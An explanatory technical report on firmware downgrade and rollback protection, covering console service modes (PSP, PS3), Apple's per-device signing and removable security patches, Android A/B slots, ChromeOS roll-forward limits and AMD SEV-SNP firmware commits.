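The flaw did not lower the fuse count. If an owner used it to return to an old version and later started the console normally, the check would fail and the console would stop, so the owner had to use the flaw at every start. No update could fix the flaw, and JonLuca notes that Nintendo closed it in hardware on later units. On both the slim Xbox 360 and the early Switch, attackers left the fuses intact and ran their own code before the comparison took place.

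### Sony's repair battery

Sony's handheld console, the PSP, had a recovery mode that could be opened without exploiting a flaw. When a PSP starts, it reads the serial number stored in its battery. Make's *Unbrick or downgrade any PSP* explains that one particular number makes the console load its software from the memory stick instead of its internal storage. Sony's repair centres used batteries with this number to revive consoles whose internal software no longer worked. PlayStation Dev Wiki's *Pandora* describes repair as the method's official purpose and says it also implicitly allowed downgrading.

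On 22 August 2007, a group of hobbyists called Team C+D released software that turned an ordinary battery into a service battery and prepared a matching memory stick. They named the combination Pandora's Battery, and Hackaday (2007) covered it the next day. According to PlayStation Dev Wiki's *JigKick Battery* (Sony's name for the original service battery), Pandora's Battery could install firmware version 1.50 on any first-generation PSP, whatever version it had been running. Hobbyists valued 1.50 because it would run their own programs.

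The battery number was the simple part, since it only determined where the console looked for software. The group also had to work out how to make their own start-up program that the console would accept. A stronger check on the memory stick's contents would have made the copied battery much less useful.

Many owners used the copy as Sony's technicians used the original, to repair consoles. HITB's *Bricked PSP?* (2009) recommended it to people whose experiments had ruined their console's software. According to ConsoleMods Wiki's *PSP:JigKick Battery*, the accessory maker Datel sold ready-made service batteries and a device that switched a battery between the service number and an ordinary one.

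Sony could not stop the millions of PSPs it had already sold from responding to the copied battery's signal. It changed new consoles several times so that the battery had no effect on later second-generation PSPs or on any third-generation PSP.

### The PlayStation 3's service key

The PlayStation 3 used the blocklist approach, checking a signed list of revoked software rather than a version floor in fuses. The console stored this list in the same rewritable storage as everything else. Benadjila and Renard point out that it therefore could not detect someone restoring an old copy of the whole storage, including the old list.

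This mattered from the late summer of 2010, when a USB stick called PSJailbreak went on sale for over $100. It exploited a flaw in firmware versions up to 3.41 and let owners run copied games. Sony closed the flaw in version 3.42. Owners who had already updated had to go back to 3.41, apply the jailbreak and then update again, a procedure that Christian Science Monitor's *PS3 update* called convoluted.

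The most convenient way back was the console's service mode. Sony's repair centres opened it with a special USB stick, which had to pass two checks:

- The console sent the stick a challenge, and the stick had to answer it using a secret number that the console also knew.
- The console then ran a program from the stick, but only if the program had Sony's signature.

Both checks failed. Every PlayStation 3 contained the same secret in its system software, and hobbyists who managed to read that software found it. They could not yet forge Sony's signature, but somebody leaked a genuine Sony service program that would install any version of the system software. With the secret and the leaked program, hobbyists could make a stick that did what a repair centre could do. Parts of the system had already been public for some time. ConsoleMods Wiki's *PS3:Scene History* dates the first detailed description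 of the service mode to November 2008 and a leak of some set-up files to January 2009.

Copies of the service stick soon ran on many kinds of hardware. Brandon Wilson's *PS3Jig* let a PSP act as the stick, so one Sony console could downgrade another. According to Wilson's page, the program was typically used for downgrading and could also recover some consoles after a failed downgrade.

Sony changed the secret and revoked the leaked program. The secret was in software, unlike the PSP's battery signal, so an update could replace it on consoles people already owned, if they installed the update. The change also made the old tools risky to use. GameBrew's *PS3Jig*, which dates the program to February 2011, warns against running it on version 3.56, and Wilson explains that a console on that version had no way out of service mode.

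It's hard to say how well the new secret would have held up, because a larger failure came to light at the end of 2010. A group of hobbyists showed that Sony had used the same number in every signature when it should have picked a random one each time, and that two signatures were enough to calculate the private key. People could then sign their own software for the console, and a version floor doesn't stop someone who holds the signing key. Sony rebuilt the start-up sequence around a key that was still secret, but lost that one too. Only newly made consoles got a lasting repair.

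### What a copied tool is worth

Sony had a reasonable motive for keeping its recovery tools simple: repair centres have to revive consoles whose software is too damaged to display a menu or connect to a network, and a fixed signal works even then. But the same signal works on every unit and doesn't identify the sender. If a reversion path relies on one shared secret or one physical signal, anyone who copies it can downgrade the device.

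That conclusion holds only if the recovery path can take the device below its floor. If the PlayStation 3 had also kept a floor in fuses and checked it at every start, a copied service stick could still have installed 3.41, but the console would not have run it. The Xbox 360 did have such fuses, and its factory mode switched off the check that used them. Most repairs don't need an exemption from the floor, because the newest version can revive a console with damaged software as well as an old one can. But a console that the newest version broke needs an older release or a reissued one. If only an older release exists, the repair tool has to be able to bypass the floor, which is also the ability that makes it worth stealing.

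A key that permits downgrades on only one device limits the damage if it is stolen. Someone who extracted the key from one Xbox 360 could downgrade that console and no other. Benadjila and Renard criticise Microsoft for letting software read the key at all, however, because a single successful attack gives control of the console for the rest of its life.

An approval that works only once must include something that changes each time. The PlayStation 3's challenge was presumably meant to do this, to stop anyone from recording a repair centre's answer and replaying it. It failed because every console contained the secret needed to compute new answers. A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the secret to itself. The device sends its serial number, a fresh random number and the version it wants to install, the manufacturer signs all of these together, and the device checks the signature as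 it would for an update. Apple approves iPhone software in roughly this way, with a separate approval for each device and request.

| What permits the reversion | What a copy of it gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| A signal or secret common to all units | Every unit, until the maker changes the secret or the hardware |
| A secret unique to one device | That device, for as long as it lasts |
| A signature over one device, one version and one random number | Nothing, once the device has used that number |

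The approach in the bottom row would have blocked the copied battery and the copied USB stick. It would not have protected the Switch's recovery mode, where an attacker's program ran before any such check could run. It also doesn't determine which requests to approve, because an owner with a real fault and an attacker both ask for the same older version.

Individual approval also works only while somebody is there to give it. The copied PSP battery needed no permission from Sony, so it remained useful after Sony lost interest in the console. It did not work on later models, whose owners waited more than a decade for an equivalent. *PSP Release* (2021) reports that a tool called Baryon Sweeper, which revives dead second- and third-generation PSPs in much the same way, appeared in January 2021.

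## Apple's signing server and removable patches

An iPhone needs Apple's permission each time it installs system software. Each permission covers one device, one version and one random number. This kind of approval would have blocked the copied PSP battery and the PlayStation 3 service stick. Apple keeps the record of acceptable versions on its own servers instead of on the phone and can raise or lower the minimum version, whereas a minimum set by blowing fuses can only be raised.

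### How a phone gets its approval

Apple sets out the procedure in *Apple Platform Security*, its security guide, in the edition of January 2026:

1. The device sends Apple's authorisation server its Exclusive Chip Identification (ECID), which is a number unique to its processor, a hash of each part of the software it is about to install, and a random number.
2. The server looks for those hashes among the versions that Apple currently permits. If it finds no match, it signs nothing and the installation can't go ahead.
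3. If it finds a match, it adds the ECID to the hashes, signs the result and sends it back.
4. When the device starts, it checks that the signature is Apple's and that the software in storage, together with its own ECID, matches what the server signed.

Apple's *Secure software updates*, a web page with much of the same wording, calls the random number a nonce, the usual name in cryptography for a number that serves only once. Apple doesn't spell out where the nonce ends up, but it can do its job only if the server signs it along with the rest. An approval is then

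Apple's signature over (ECID, hashes of the software, nonce).

Suppose an owner saved an approval for iOS 26.6.2 on 20 September 2026, the day before Apple stopped issuing them. The phone had sent the nonce 5831 (real nonces are much longer), so the saved approval contains 5831. In October the owner tries to return to 26.6.2. The phone generates a new nonce, 9047, but the server refuses to sign, so the owner gives the phone the saved approval. Its signature is genuine, and its ECID and hashes match, but the phone rejects it because it contains 5831 instead of 9047. Without the nonce, the saved approval would have worked on that phone indefinitely. The ECID prevents the owner from using an approval issued for someone else's phone.

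This protection works only if nobody can choose the nonce. Someone who could make the phone generate 5831 again could use the saved approval.

A phone doesn't need a new approval to restart. Apple's description of the start-up check includes the signature, the hashes and the ECID but not the nonce, presumably because a phone must be able to start without a network. The server's minimum version therefore applies only to installation, and an owner who prefers iOS 26.6.2 can keep running it for years if nothing forces a reinstallation. Because the phone requests approval before it installs anything, an owner whose request fails should still have a working phone. The OnePlus owners didn't have this protection, since their phones rejected the old files only after writing them.

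### The signing window

People who follow Apple's releases call the period when its server approves a version that version's signing window. *iPhone users running iOS 27 can no longer downgrade to iOS 26* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the window for iOS 26.6.2 closed on 21 September 2026, which ended downgrades from iOS 27. A downgrade needs an installable file as well as a signature, and *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.6.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 27* (Levytam, 2026) points out that Apple published no file for restoring an iPhone to iOS 26.7, a later version of the old system.

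Apple sometimes blocks downgrades soon after fixing a serious vulnerability. In July 2026, it stopped signing iOS 26.5 and 26.5.1 after releasing a critical security fix, according to *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release* (Hall, 2026).

Two days after that report, Apple showed that it can also lower the floor. On 9 July it stopped approving old iOS versions for several very old devices. 3DMGame's *苹果停止老机型iOS签名验证 部分机型降级通道封死* (2026) lists them, including iOS 10.3.3 for the iPhone 5c and iOS 9.3.5 and 9.3.6 for some models of the iPad 2 and the first iPad mini. The iPhone 5c never received anything newer than 10.3.3, so owners who needed to reinstall its software presumably had no version the server would accept. On a phone that enforces its floor with fuses, raising the floor above every release would have been permanent. Mendes (2026) noted in an update to the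 headline of *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads* that Apple then restored the approvals. Whether the stop was a mistake or a change of plan, Apple could reverse it without changing anything on the devices.

The oldest iOS version Apple will sign can also differ between devices on the same day. On 26 September 2014, Apple stopped signing iOS 7.1.2 for devices that could run iOS 8. Owners of the iPhone 4, which couldn't run iOS 8, still had access to iOS 7.1.2, according to AppleInsider's *Apple stops iOS 7.1.2 code signing, restricts downgrading from iOS 8*.

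"Floor" is a slightly loose word here, because the server has a list of permitted versions instead of a single minimum. Apple could refuse a faulty release while still approving the one before it, which is impossible with a floor set in fuses. Microsoft's attestation service for Azure Sphere has the same flexibility, though it checks what a device is already running rather than what it may install.

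### Who has to be there to say yes

This system makes devices permanently dependent on Apple's servers. Apple states that any device with an Apple-designed chip always needs a network connection to Apple to update. An office can store copies of the update files on one of its own Macs, but each iPhone there must still contact Apple for approval. Nobody could repair an iPhone by reinstalling its software during a server outage, or ever again if Apple shut the servers down permanently.

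Apple runs the signing server and decides when it stops approving an old release for everyone. Like the phone, the server can't tell an owner escaping a fault from an attacker, so it must approve the old release for both or for neither. Anyone who took control of the server and its signing key could approve every old release for every device, or approve nothing.

Apple gives the owners of some Macs more control over rollback. Intel Macs with Apple's T2 security chip normally require approval specific to the device, much as iPhones do. But the owner can select a setting called Medium Security, under which the Mac accepts a "global" signature that is valid on any Mac indefinitely. Apple says this setting doesn't attempt to prevent rollback attacks. iPhones and iPads have no equivalent, so their owners can't choose to allow rollback. Some proposals for governed AI chips would likewise set the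 minimum version from outside the device, by including it in licences.

### The update that stopped phone calls

On 24 September 2014, Apple released iOS 8.0.1, the first update to the week-old iOS 8. It cut off the mobile network and disabled the Touch ID fingerprint reader on many iPhone 6 and 6 Plus phones, which had gone on sale five days earlier. Older models seem to have been unaffected. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Apple offers fix for iPhones affected by iOS 8 problems*, reports that *TIME* installed the update on an iPhone 5c without these problems.

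Apple withdrew the update within an hour, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple iOS 8 update cripples phones. How to fix it*. That stopped further installations but did not fix phones that already had the update. Apple told CNBC that fewer than 40,000 phones had it, a figure that 9to5Mac's *Apple releases iOS 8.0.2 to address cellular and Touch ID issues* repeats.

Apple published a way for these owners to go back to iOS 8.0. Fortune's *Two Apple screw up stories in one day* (2014) includes Apple's statement that they could reinstall iOS 8 through iTunes, the program then used to manage iPhones from a computer. According to Fitzpatrick, the owner connected the phone, backed it up, downloaded the iOS 8.0 file for the right model, and held down a key while clicking "Check for Update" so that iTunes would offer to use that file. A phone with no mobile signal could still get Apple's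 approval, presumably through the computer's connection. An owner without a computer had to borrow one or wait.

Reinstalling iOS 8.0 also brought back a bug in its health features, and Apple warned that the Health app wouldn't work afterward. Nor could owners restore their iCloud backups to the earlier version. Losing the Health app was still much better than losing the ability to make calls, and owners had that choice only because Apple was still signing 8.0. Fitzpatrick notes that Apple doesn't usually endorse going back to an earlier version.

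Apple released the repaired version, 8.0.2, on Thursday evening. eWEEK's *Apple Quickly Launches New iOS 8 Replacement Update to Fix Flaws* puts the gap at about 36 hours. In *Apple fights back* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014), an Apple spokesperson says the new version fixed the fault and kept the improvements originally in 8.0.1. It may not have fixed the problem for everyone, since AppleInsider mentions iPhone 6 owners in Australia who still had network trouble.

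By 2 December 2014, Apple had stopped allowing downgrades to iOS 8.0. iClarified's *Apple Stops Signing iOS 8.1, Downgrades No Longer Possible* (2014) reported that day that Apple had stopped signing even 8.1, and 9to5Mac's *Apple closes iOS 8.1 signing window, eliminating chance to downgrade* named 8.1.1 as the earliest version still available. Owners therefore had at most ten weeks to return to 8.0, and most of them needed a day and a half. If a fault had taken three months to appear, they could not have gone back to 8.0.

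When Apple stopped signing iOS 8.1, it did little to hinder owners who "jailbreak" their phones, which means using a security hole to remove Apple's restrictions. Like the console owners, they usually want an old version, but a jailbreak for 8.1.1 was already out, so they had no need to go back. Enforcing a minimum version protects against holes in older releases, but not against a hole in the newest one.

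### A patch that owners could take off

In 2014, iPhone owners had to replace the whole operating system to undo one bad update. In 2022, Apple announced Rapid Security Responses, small patches that it would release between ordinary updates and mark with a letter, as in iOS 16.5.1 (a).

To make the patches removable, Apple moved the parts of the system most likely to need an urgent repair, such as the Safari browser and the WebKit engine that displays web pages, into separate sealed disk images called cryptexes. The rest of the system forms a fixed base. According to Apple, a patch alters the images and the phone obtains a separate signed approval for them, while the approval for the base stays the same. Each patch comes with an "antipatch" that undoes it. When the owner removes the patch and restarts the phone, every image returns to its state at the last full update.

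On Monday 10 July 2023, Apple (2023) issued the removable patch 16.5.1 (a) to close a hole in WebKit that let a malicious web page run an attacker's code on the phone. Apple knew of a report that somebody was already exploiting it. Users then got errors on Facebook, Instagram, Zoom and other sites, SecurityWeek reported. SANS's *Apple Pulls Rapid Security Response Updates for WebKit Vulnerability* (2023) reported that Apple stopped distributing the patch on Tuesday, but it included an editor's note that still strongly recommended installing it.

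The websites probably broke because of a trivial detail, the "(a)" in Safari's version number. A browser sends its version to each site it visits, and Sophos' *Apple silently pulls its latest zero day update* suggests that the sites could not process the "(a)". If so, the security fix itself was sound.

According to MacRumors' *Apple Planning New Rapid Security Responses for iPhone, iPad, and Mac* (2023), Apple said on the Tuesday that a corrected patch would follow soon and that anyone who didn't want to wait could uninstall the first one. Sophos advised against uninstalling it unless the fault really interfered with work, because removal reopened a hole that attackers were using. Apple released 16.5.1 (c) on Wednesday, a date that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2023) confirms. According to Apple's notice, reproduced in a reply to TVbug5's *Security Response Update* (2023) on Apple's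 support forum, (c) contains the security content of (a) and repairs the website fault.

An owner who removed the patch on Tuesday was therefore exposed to one newly patched hole for about a day, whereas a full downgrade also undoes many fixes from earlier versions of iOS.

| | Reinstalling an older iOS | Removing a patch |
|---|---|---|
| What goes back | The whole system | The patched parts, to the last full update |
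| Who can allow it | Apple, through its server | The owner, unless an employer forbids it |
| How long it stays possible | Until Apple stops signing the old version | Until the next full update |
| What an attacker regains | Every hole closed since the old version | The holes patched since the last full update |

The owner can remove the patch until they install the next full update. That update includes the fix in its own base, where an antipatch cannot remove it. After that, the owner can return to the previous version only if the server still signs it.

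### Background Security Improvements in 2026

Rapid Security Responses fell out of use. *Rapid Security Responses Become Background Security Improvements*, a blog post that collects accounts of the change, quotes the view that Apple seemed to have abandoned them a year after their introduction. Apple then rebuilt them as Background Security Improvements, which are supported from iOS 26.1 onwards. The first came on 17 March 2026 and, like the 2023 patch, fixed a vulnerability in WebKit, according to Apple's *About the security content of Background Security Improvements for iOS 26.3.1* (2026). It was still the only one listed on Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* by August 2026, so there is little evidence that the new version works well under pressure.

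The mechanism is nearly the same, with sealed images, a separate approval and an antipatch. Apple sends the patches only to devices on the latest version, and installs them automatically unless the owner has turned off automatic installation. Apple's *Background Security Improvements support* says that owners can reapply a patch they have removed, until the next software update comes out. Apple also warns, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, that it may temporarily remove a patch that causes compatibility problems and improve it in a later update.

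Apple can withdraw the most recent patch on its own from people's devices, but an owner can only remove every patch installed since the last full update. If three patches on the same base each close a hole and the third also breaks the camera, Apple can withdraw the third and leave the other two in force. The owner has to remove all three to get the camera back, which reopens all three holes. However, the owner can act sooner, without waiting for Apple to agree that the camera is broken.

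Apple also tries to detect faults that owners might not connect with a patch. If it sees signs that a patch is making some applications crash more often, it publishes the names of those applications to a service that devices check regularly. Each device then checks its own records and offers to remove the patches if one of those applications has crashed significantly more since the patch. This would probably not have caught the fault of July 2023, because a site that blocks a browser doesn't crash anything, and every part of the phone was working as designed.

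On phones that an organisation manages, Apple lets administrators prevent users from removing the patches and, separately, enforce installation. This makes sense for a company worried that an employee will remove a patch to get a website working and reopen a security hole. But if a patch is faulty, an employee who is blocked from removing it has to wait for the administrator or Apple to act.

### When the permanent boot code has a flaw

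A flaw in the phone's earliest code could defeat this system. The phone itself checks the approvals, and the first program it runs, the boot ROM, is as unchangeable as the code that let owners into the Nintendo Switch. An attacker who takes control of the boot ROM can skip the checks, however carefully Apple manages its list.

A real example of this objection appeared on 18 June 2026, when Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) was published. It describes a way to take control of the boot ROM on Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which Apple put in the iPhones it launched in 2018 and 2019, and on the related S4 and S5 chips. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the flaw is permanent in affected devices because no software update can fully correct it. Paradigm Shift recommends moving to newer hardware. The A14 and later chips appear to be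 safe from this method.

Someone who exploits the flaw in an affected phone's boot code should be able to start software that Apple's server would never approve, including old versions of iOS. The nonce doesn't protect against this, but the fuses on the Switch didn't protect against flawed boot code either, so the flaw is not a reason to prefer fuses to a server.

Much of the scheme still works despite the attack. The attack doesn't reveal Apple's signing key, so it can't produce approvals that other phones would accept. The attacker must have the phone in hand and connect it to special equipment, which rules out an attack through a web page or a message. Paradigm Shift also says that the attack doesn't directly compromise the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards passcodes and encryption keys, but warns that control of the boot ROM may open other routes of attack. Apple says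 the Secure Enclave makes its own check against downgrades. The change presumably lasts only until the phone restarts normally, as on the Switch, because neither the attacker nor Apple can rewrite the boot ROM.

Requiring physical access protects most phone owners most of the time, because the likely attacker is a stranger far away. It does not protect them from a thief or a police force that has seized the phone. It also offers no protection where the floor exists to restrain the owner, as it did on the consoles, because the owner always has the device in hand.

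## Trial before commitment in Android, ChromeOS and AMD server processors

Apple can lower its floor because it keeps the list of acceptable versions on its own servers. A device that stores its own floor usually can't lower it, but it can wait before raising it. In the common design, the device installs the new version, runs it on trial while still accepting the old one, tests it, and then commits. Android, ChromeOS and AMD's server processors all work roughly like this, but they differ in how the decision to commit is made. On an Android phone it depends on an automatic check, on a school's or company's Chromebooks it depends on a policy that an administrator sets, and on an AMD server the company that operates the machine decides.

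### Two slots on an Android phone

Android's own rollback check, part of Verified Boot, is separate from the fuse check that stopped the OnePlus phones. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, the guide that comes with the code, calls the SVN the "rollback index" and the floor the "stored rollback index". A locked phone applies the usual acceptance rule to these numbers.

A system can carry several indexes, because different organisations may sign different parts of it, and every index has to pass. If the stored indexes are 42 and 101, a system with 43 and 100 fails because 100 is lower than 101. The manufacturer chooses the numbers when it builds the software. The guide recommends raising them regularly, but if a manufacturer never sets an index, every release has an index of 0 and the comparison can't block older releases.

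The phone keeps the stored indexes in tamper-evident storage, where the start-up code can detect whether Android has altered them. Unlike fuses, this storage allows the floor to be lowered, but only when the owner unlocks or relocks the bootloader. The phone should then erase the owner's data and reset every stored index to zero. It must first confirm that somebody is physically present, for instance by asking for a button press. A remote attacker therefore can't lower the floor this way, and a thief who does so loses the data on the phone.

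On a phone with two slots, like the Pixels, suppose slot A holds a system with index 42, the stored index is also 42, and an update puts a system with index 43 into slot B. The phone should raise the stored index only from a slot that carries the mark "successful". A successful update then goes like this:

| Moment | Slot B | Stored index | Can slot A still start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone has written the update | Untried | 42 | Yes |
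| The phone starts from slot B | On trial | 42 | Yes |
| The check finishes | Successful | 42 | Yes |
| The phone restarts | Successful | 43 | No |

The bootloader raises the index at the first restart after the check, before it starts Android. A phone that rarely restarts can therefore stay in its trial period for weeks.

Suppose the system in slot B crashes during start-up. The bootloader accepts it, because 43 is higher than 42, but the system crashes before it can receive the mark. After repeated failures, the bootloader stops trying slot B and starts slot A, whose number, 42, still equals the stored index. If the phone had raised the index as soon as slot B passed its signature check, it would have no system to run, because slot B crashes and slot A would be too old.

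Android Open Source Project's *update verifier* checks the new system only for corrupted data. If it finishes the check, it marks the slot it is running from as successful. Owners may not learn that a trial has failed. An update program can notify them that the phone has fallen back to the old version, but Google's typically doesn't, according to Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*.

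Committing also removes the phone's fallback. After the restart in the last row, slot A still holds a complete system, but the phone will not start from that slot until another update overwrites it. The Pixels' bootloaders had the same problem, and in its instructions for the May 2025 update, Google tells owners to update the second slot only after the phone has started the new version successfully at least once. An owner who updated it sooner would replace a working fallback with a second copy of an untested release.

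The Android guide describes another rule for systems whose users may return to an earlier version at any time. The device sets the stored index to the highest value that still lets every bootable slot start, which in this example is 42. The fallback slot can therefore always start. NVIDIA's Jetson boards treat their two configuration tables in much the same way. But the stored index stays behind the running version while the old slot remains bootable, and the device has to verify every slot at each start, which can slow startup. The code that implemented this rule is deprecated. Android itself supports going back only when the new version doesn't work.

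### ChromeOS and the roll-forward limit

Automatic fallback doesn't help when a device starts normally after an update but a school's exam software no longer works on it. In such cases, an administrator can roll back ChromeOS, the system on Chromebook laptops. According to Google's *Roll back ChromeOS to a previous version*, managed devices on the ordinary release channel can return to any of the last three versions. Google suggests trying the rollback on a small group of devices first to check that it solves the problem.

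The administrator selects a target version and permits rollback. According to Chromium OS's *OOBE Config Save and Restore Utilities*, the documentation for a set of helper programs, the laptop reports to Google's update server at its next update check that it is allowed to roll back. It then downloads and installs a rollback image, if Google has one for that version, and prepares to erase its data. Device-wide network settings survive, but users lose anything saved only on the laptop.

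None of this would work if the laptop's floor had already risen past the target. ChromeOS keeps a floor for its kernel, the core of the operating system, in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. An ordinary start would raise the floor to the version of the kernel on the laptop. To prevent that, the start-up code also reads a number called the maximum roll-forward, which caps the increase. The code by Chromium OS (2020) amounts to

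new floor = max(old floor, min(kernel version, roll-forward limit)).

Because of the outer "max", a low limit can stop the floor from rising but can never lower it. A comment in the code reads, "we're limiting rollforward, not allowing rollback".

For example, suppose releases 140, 141, 142 and 143 have kernel versions 6, 6, 7 and 8, and the floor is 6. On a managed laptop running release 143, the earliest release the administrator may want is 140, so the limit is 6. The new floor is max(6, min(8, 6)) = 6, and all three older releases remain usable. A consumer's laptop has no effective limit, so its floor rises immediately to 8 and all three become unusable. By release 145, the earliest permitted release is 142, so the managed laptop's limit and floor rise to 7, and releases 140 and 141 become unusable there too.

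ChromeOS waits a few releases before committing to a new version floor, instead of committing after a test. The delay is counted in releases rather than days, so a laptop that stops receiving updates keeps its old floor indefinitely.

Kavanagh's *installer* (2018), a change to the installation program, sets the limit to 0 when somebody reinstalls ChromeOS from recovery, so the floor can't rise before the laptop has received its organisation's policy. The update program then chooses a limit based on that policy and the earliest release it permits. In 2018 the default was four releases back. (Google's current page offers three, so either the default has changed or the two count differently.) Consumer laptops, and managed ones with rollback disabled, get a limit of infinity. Chromium OS's *update_engine*, a change to the update program, makes it wait until it has determined that the new image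 will boot before it writes the limit.

Another exception is that the code does not raise the kernel floor until the firmware's own trial is over. A firmware update usually also changes the key that approves kernels, so the new firmware can start only the new kernel and the old firmware only the old one. If the laptop raised the floor during the firmware's trial and the new firmware then failed, the laptop would return to the old firmware, and the only kernel that firmware can start would be below the floor. As with the stranded Pixel bootloaders, committing one of two interdependent parts too early can disable the other's fallback.

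### What the held-back floor exposes

Google warns that earlier versions of ChromeOS expose users to known security issues. Holding back the minimum version also exposes laptops that never roll back. In the example, every managed laptop on release 143 would still start the kernel from release 140, so somebody who could write that old signed release to a laptop's storage would reopen any holes that Google had closed in the last three releases. The start-up code that enforces the minimum version doesn't check whether anyone has erased the laptop first.

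Organisations accept this exposure by default, because Google lets managed devices return to the last three versions even where a release has rollback protection, though it occasionally blocks a particular version for them too. Administrators who want the protection always on have to ask Google support, and Google warns that this might stop the organisation from using rollback to end an outage.

Rollback is also less dependable than the policy suggests. It isn't available on ChromeOS Flex, the edition for ordinary PCs, or on devices whose only networks use certificates to log in. Google concedes that administrators have difficulty telling which of their devices have firmware or kernel rollback protection, so some will presumably find out during an outage.

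### Three versions on an AMD server

On a Chromebook, the administrator who can delay the commit also wants the laptops to be safe. In a cloud data centre, the party that can delay it may not share the customer's interest in safety. The customer rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with other customers' machines. The cloud company controls the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs the virtual machines. SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), a feature of AMD's server processors, protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor. But it relies on firmware in a small security processor, and the hypervisor updates that firmware.

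A customer therefore wants to know whether the cloud company could put back old firmware with a known hole. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) separates three values that bear on this:

| Value | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The firmware running now | Installing firmware |
| Committed | The oldest firmware the hypervisor can return to | The commit command |
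| Reported | The security level used to derive the key that signs attestation reports | The hypervisor, within a limit, or the commit command |

The firmware tracks the current and committed values both as an ordinary version number, such as 1.51.21, and as a set of SVNs for the firmware and the components it depends on, including the security processor's boot program and operating system. The reported value exists only as a set of SVNs.

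In AMD's example of a trial, a server starts with version 1.51.1, and the hypervisor installs 1.51.21. The current version is now 1.51.21, but the committed version is still 1.51.1, and AMD calls the new firmware provisional. The hypervisor can then commit 1.51.21 or reinstall 1.51.1. The firmware rejects any other update in the meantime.

This rule is stricter than an ordinary floor, which would accept every version from 1.51.1 upwards. During the trial exactly one older version is available, so an attacker can't choose among several to find the most useful vulnerability. The rule also prevents a cloud company from installing one trial version on top of another. If 1.51.21 is faulty and AMD releases 1.51.22 to fix it, the company must either commit the faulty version first or, more sensibly, go back to 1.51.1 and install 1.51.22 from there.

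The commit command copies the current version into the committed version and the current SVNs into both the committed and reported SVNs. It performs no test of its own, and a success code is the only result AMD lists. Afterwards, the hypervisor can't return to an earlier version or SVN. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, classes the command as one for the hypervisor's side, so the customer can't issue it.

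Committing may also create work. Many cloud companies' servers can sign reports with a key that AMD supplies to the company instead of one derived from the individual chip. If the commit changes the reported SVNs, the firmware deletes the loaded key material, and the company has to load replacement material from AMD before customers can use these signatures again. A company with thousands of servers would want to prepare for this, which is one innocent reason for a late commit.

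Rolling back to an earlier version is useful only if the data are still usable afterward. ChromeOS avoids this problem by erasing the laptop. Users who returned to iOS 8.0 couldn't restore their iCloud backups. AMD's firmware can change versions while customers' virtual machines are running, so it has to convert its records about those machines. AMD guarantees that, after a rollback, these records can always be converted back to the committed version.

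The firmware protects customers' encrypted data in a similar way. A virtual machine can request an encryption key tied to a particular security level. Newer firmware can derive the keys for older levels, but older firmware cannot derive the keys for newer ones. If a customer encrypted files with a key for the trial version and the server then returned to the old firmware, the old firmware could not derive that key again. AMD's firmware therefore rejects requests for keys above the committed level.

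### What a remote customer can check

A customer's virtual machine can ask the firmware for a signed attestation report that lists the current and committed versions. If the current version is 1.51.21 and the committed version is 1.51.1, the new firmware is still on trial and the cloud company can restore 1.51.1. If both are 1.51.21, the company can no longer go back. The committed version can only rise, so even an old report is good evidence that the server won't return to anything earlier than the committed version it lists, though the current version may be out of date. Caliptra, an open design for the security component of data-centre chips, has a comparable field for the minimum version.

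pkg.go.dev's *validate* (2024), a library for checking these reports, can make this comparison automatically. Its PermitProvisionalFirmware option allows the committed value to be lower than the current one. With the option off, the two must be equal, so the customer rejects any server whose firmware is still on trial. Customers can separately require a minimum security level, including for the firmware that was running when their virtual machine started.

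The reported value can be lower than the version the server is running. The processor derives the signing key from secrets in the chip and from the reported SVNs, so changing the reported value changes the key, and customers then need to fetch a new certificate. A cloud company can keep the reported value low after an update so that customers' checks don't fail before they have the certificate. AMD doesn't let the company set it above the committed value. The specification gives the default as the current value in one passage and as the committed value in another. The committed value fits better with AMD's rule that the signing key never goes above the committed level during a trial.

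This arrangement doesn't force operators to commit new firmware, but it lets customers refuse a server whose operator hasn't committed it. If the most cautious customers reject provisional firmware, the trial doesn't test their workloads, and a fault that affects only those workloads appears after the commit.

### Faults that a health check misses

Automatic checks mostly detect machines that don't work. Android's verifier finds corrupted data, and repeated crashes trigger the fallback. AMD's newer firmware tries to return to the committed version if it detects that it can't proceed safely. Some older versions can't do this and accept only a firmware installation until the hypervisor restores the committed version. If the automatic return fails, the firmware's behaviour becomes unpredictable, and AMD recommends restarting the server.

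A faulty rule on a governed AI chip, such as one that refuses a hospital's legitimate job, produces none of these symptoms. If the hospital first submitted that job three weeks after the update, a chip that commits the way an Android phone does would probably have raised its floor at a restart long before then. An AMD server whose operator had not yet committed could still return to the earlier version, as could a Chromebook within its three releases, because a successful start alone does not make either one commit.

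A better test would have the operator submit jobs that the rules should permit and jobs they should forbid, then check the chip's decisions before committing. This would catch a misplaced decimal point in a limit on computing power. It would be less useful against an oversight, because people who forgot the hospital's job when writing the rule may well forget it again when writing the test. To catch oversights, the trial has to last until real users complain, so its length should depend on how rare the affected work is.

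### Blocking the commit

Trusted Firmware-A's threat model warns of blocked-commit attacks, in which an attacker prolongs the trial to keep the old version available. The three systems would be open to this in different ways. On an Android phone, the bootloader raises the index, but it depends on a mark that the new system sets. An attacker who gained control of the new system before it set the mark could withhold it. The bootloader would presumably count later restarts as failures and automatically return to the old slot. On a Chromebook, the roll-forward limit is in a different memory from the TPM's protected floor. If an attacker could set the limit to 0, the floor would stop rising, although it could not fall. On an AMD server, the operator could prolong the trial by never issuing the commit command, because the specification sets no deadline.

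A designer who uses a deadline as a defence must also choose what the device does when it expires, and each choice helps some attacker.

| If no commit arrives, the device | An attacker who blocked it gets | An owner with a faulty update gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on trial | The option of going back, for as long as the block lasts | More time to notice the fault |
| Returns to the old version | The old version and its holes | An automatic repair |
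| Commits anyway | Nothing | A permanent fault, unless somebody noticed in time |
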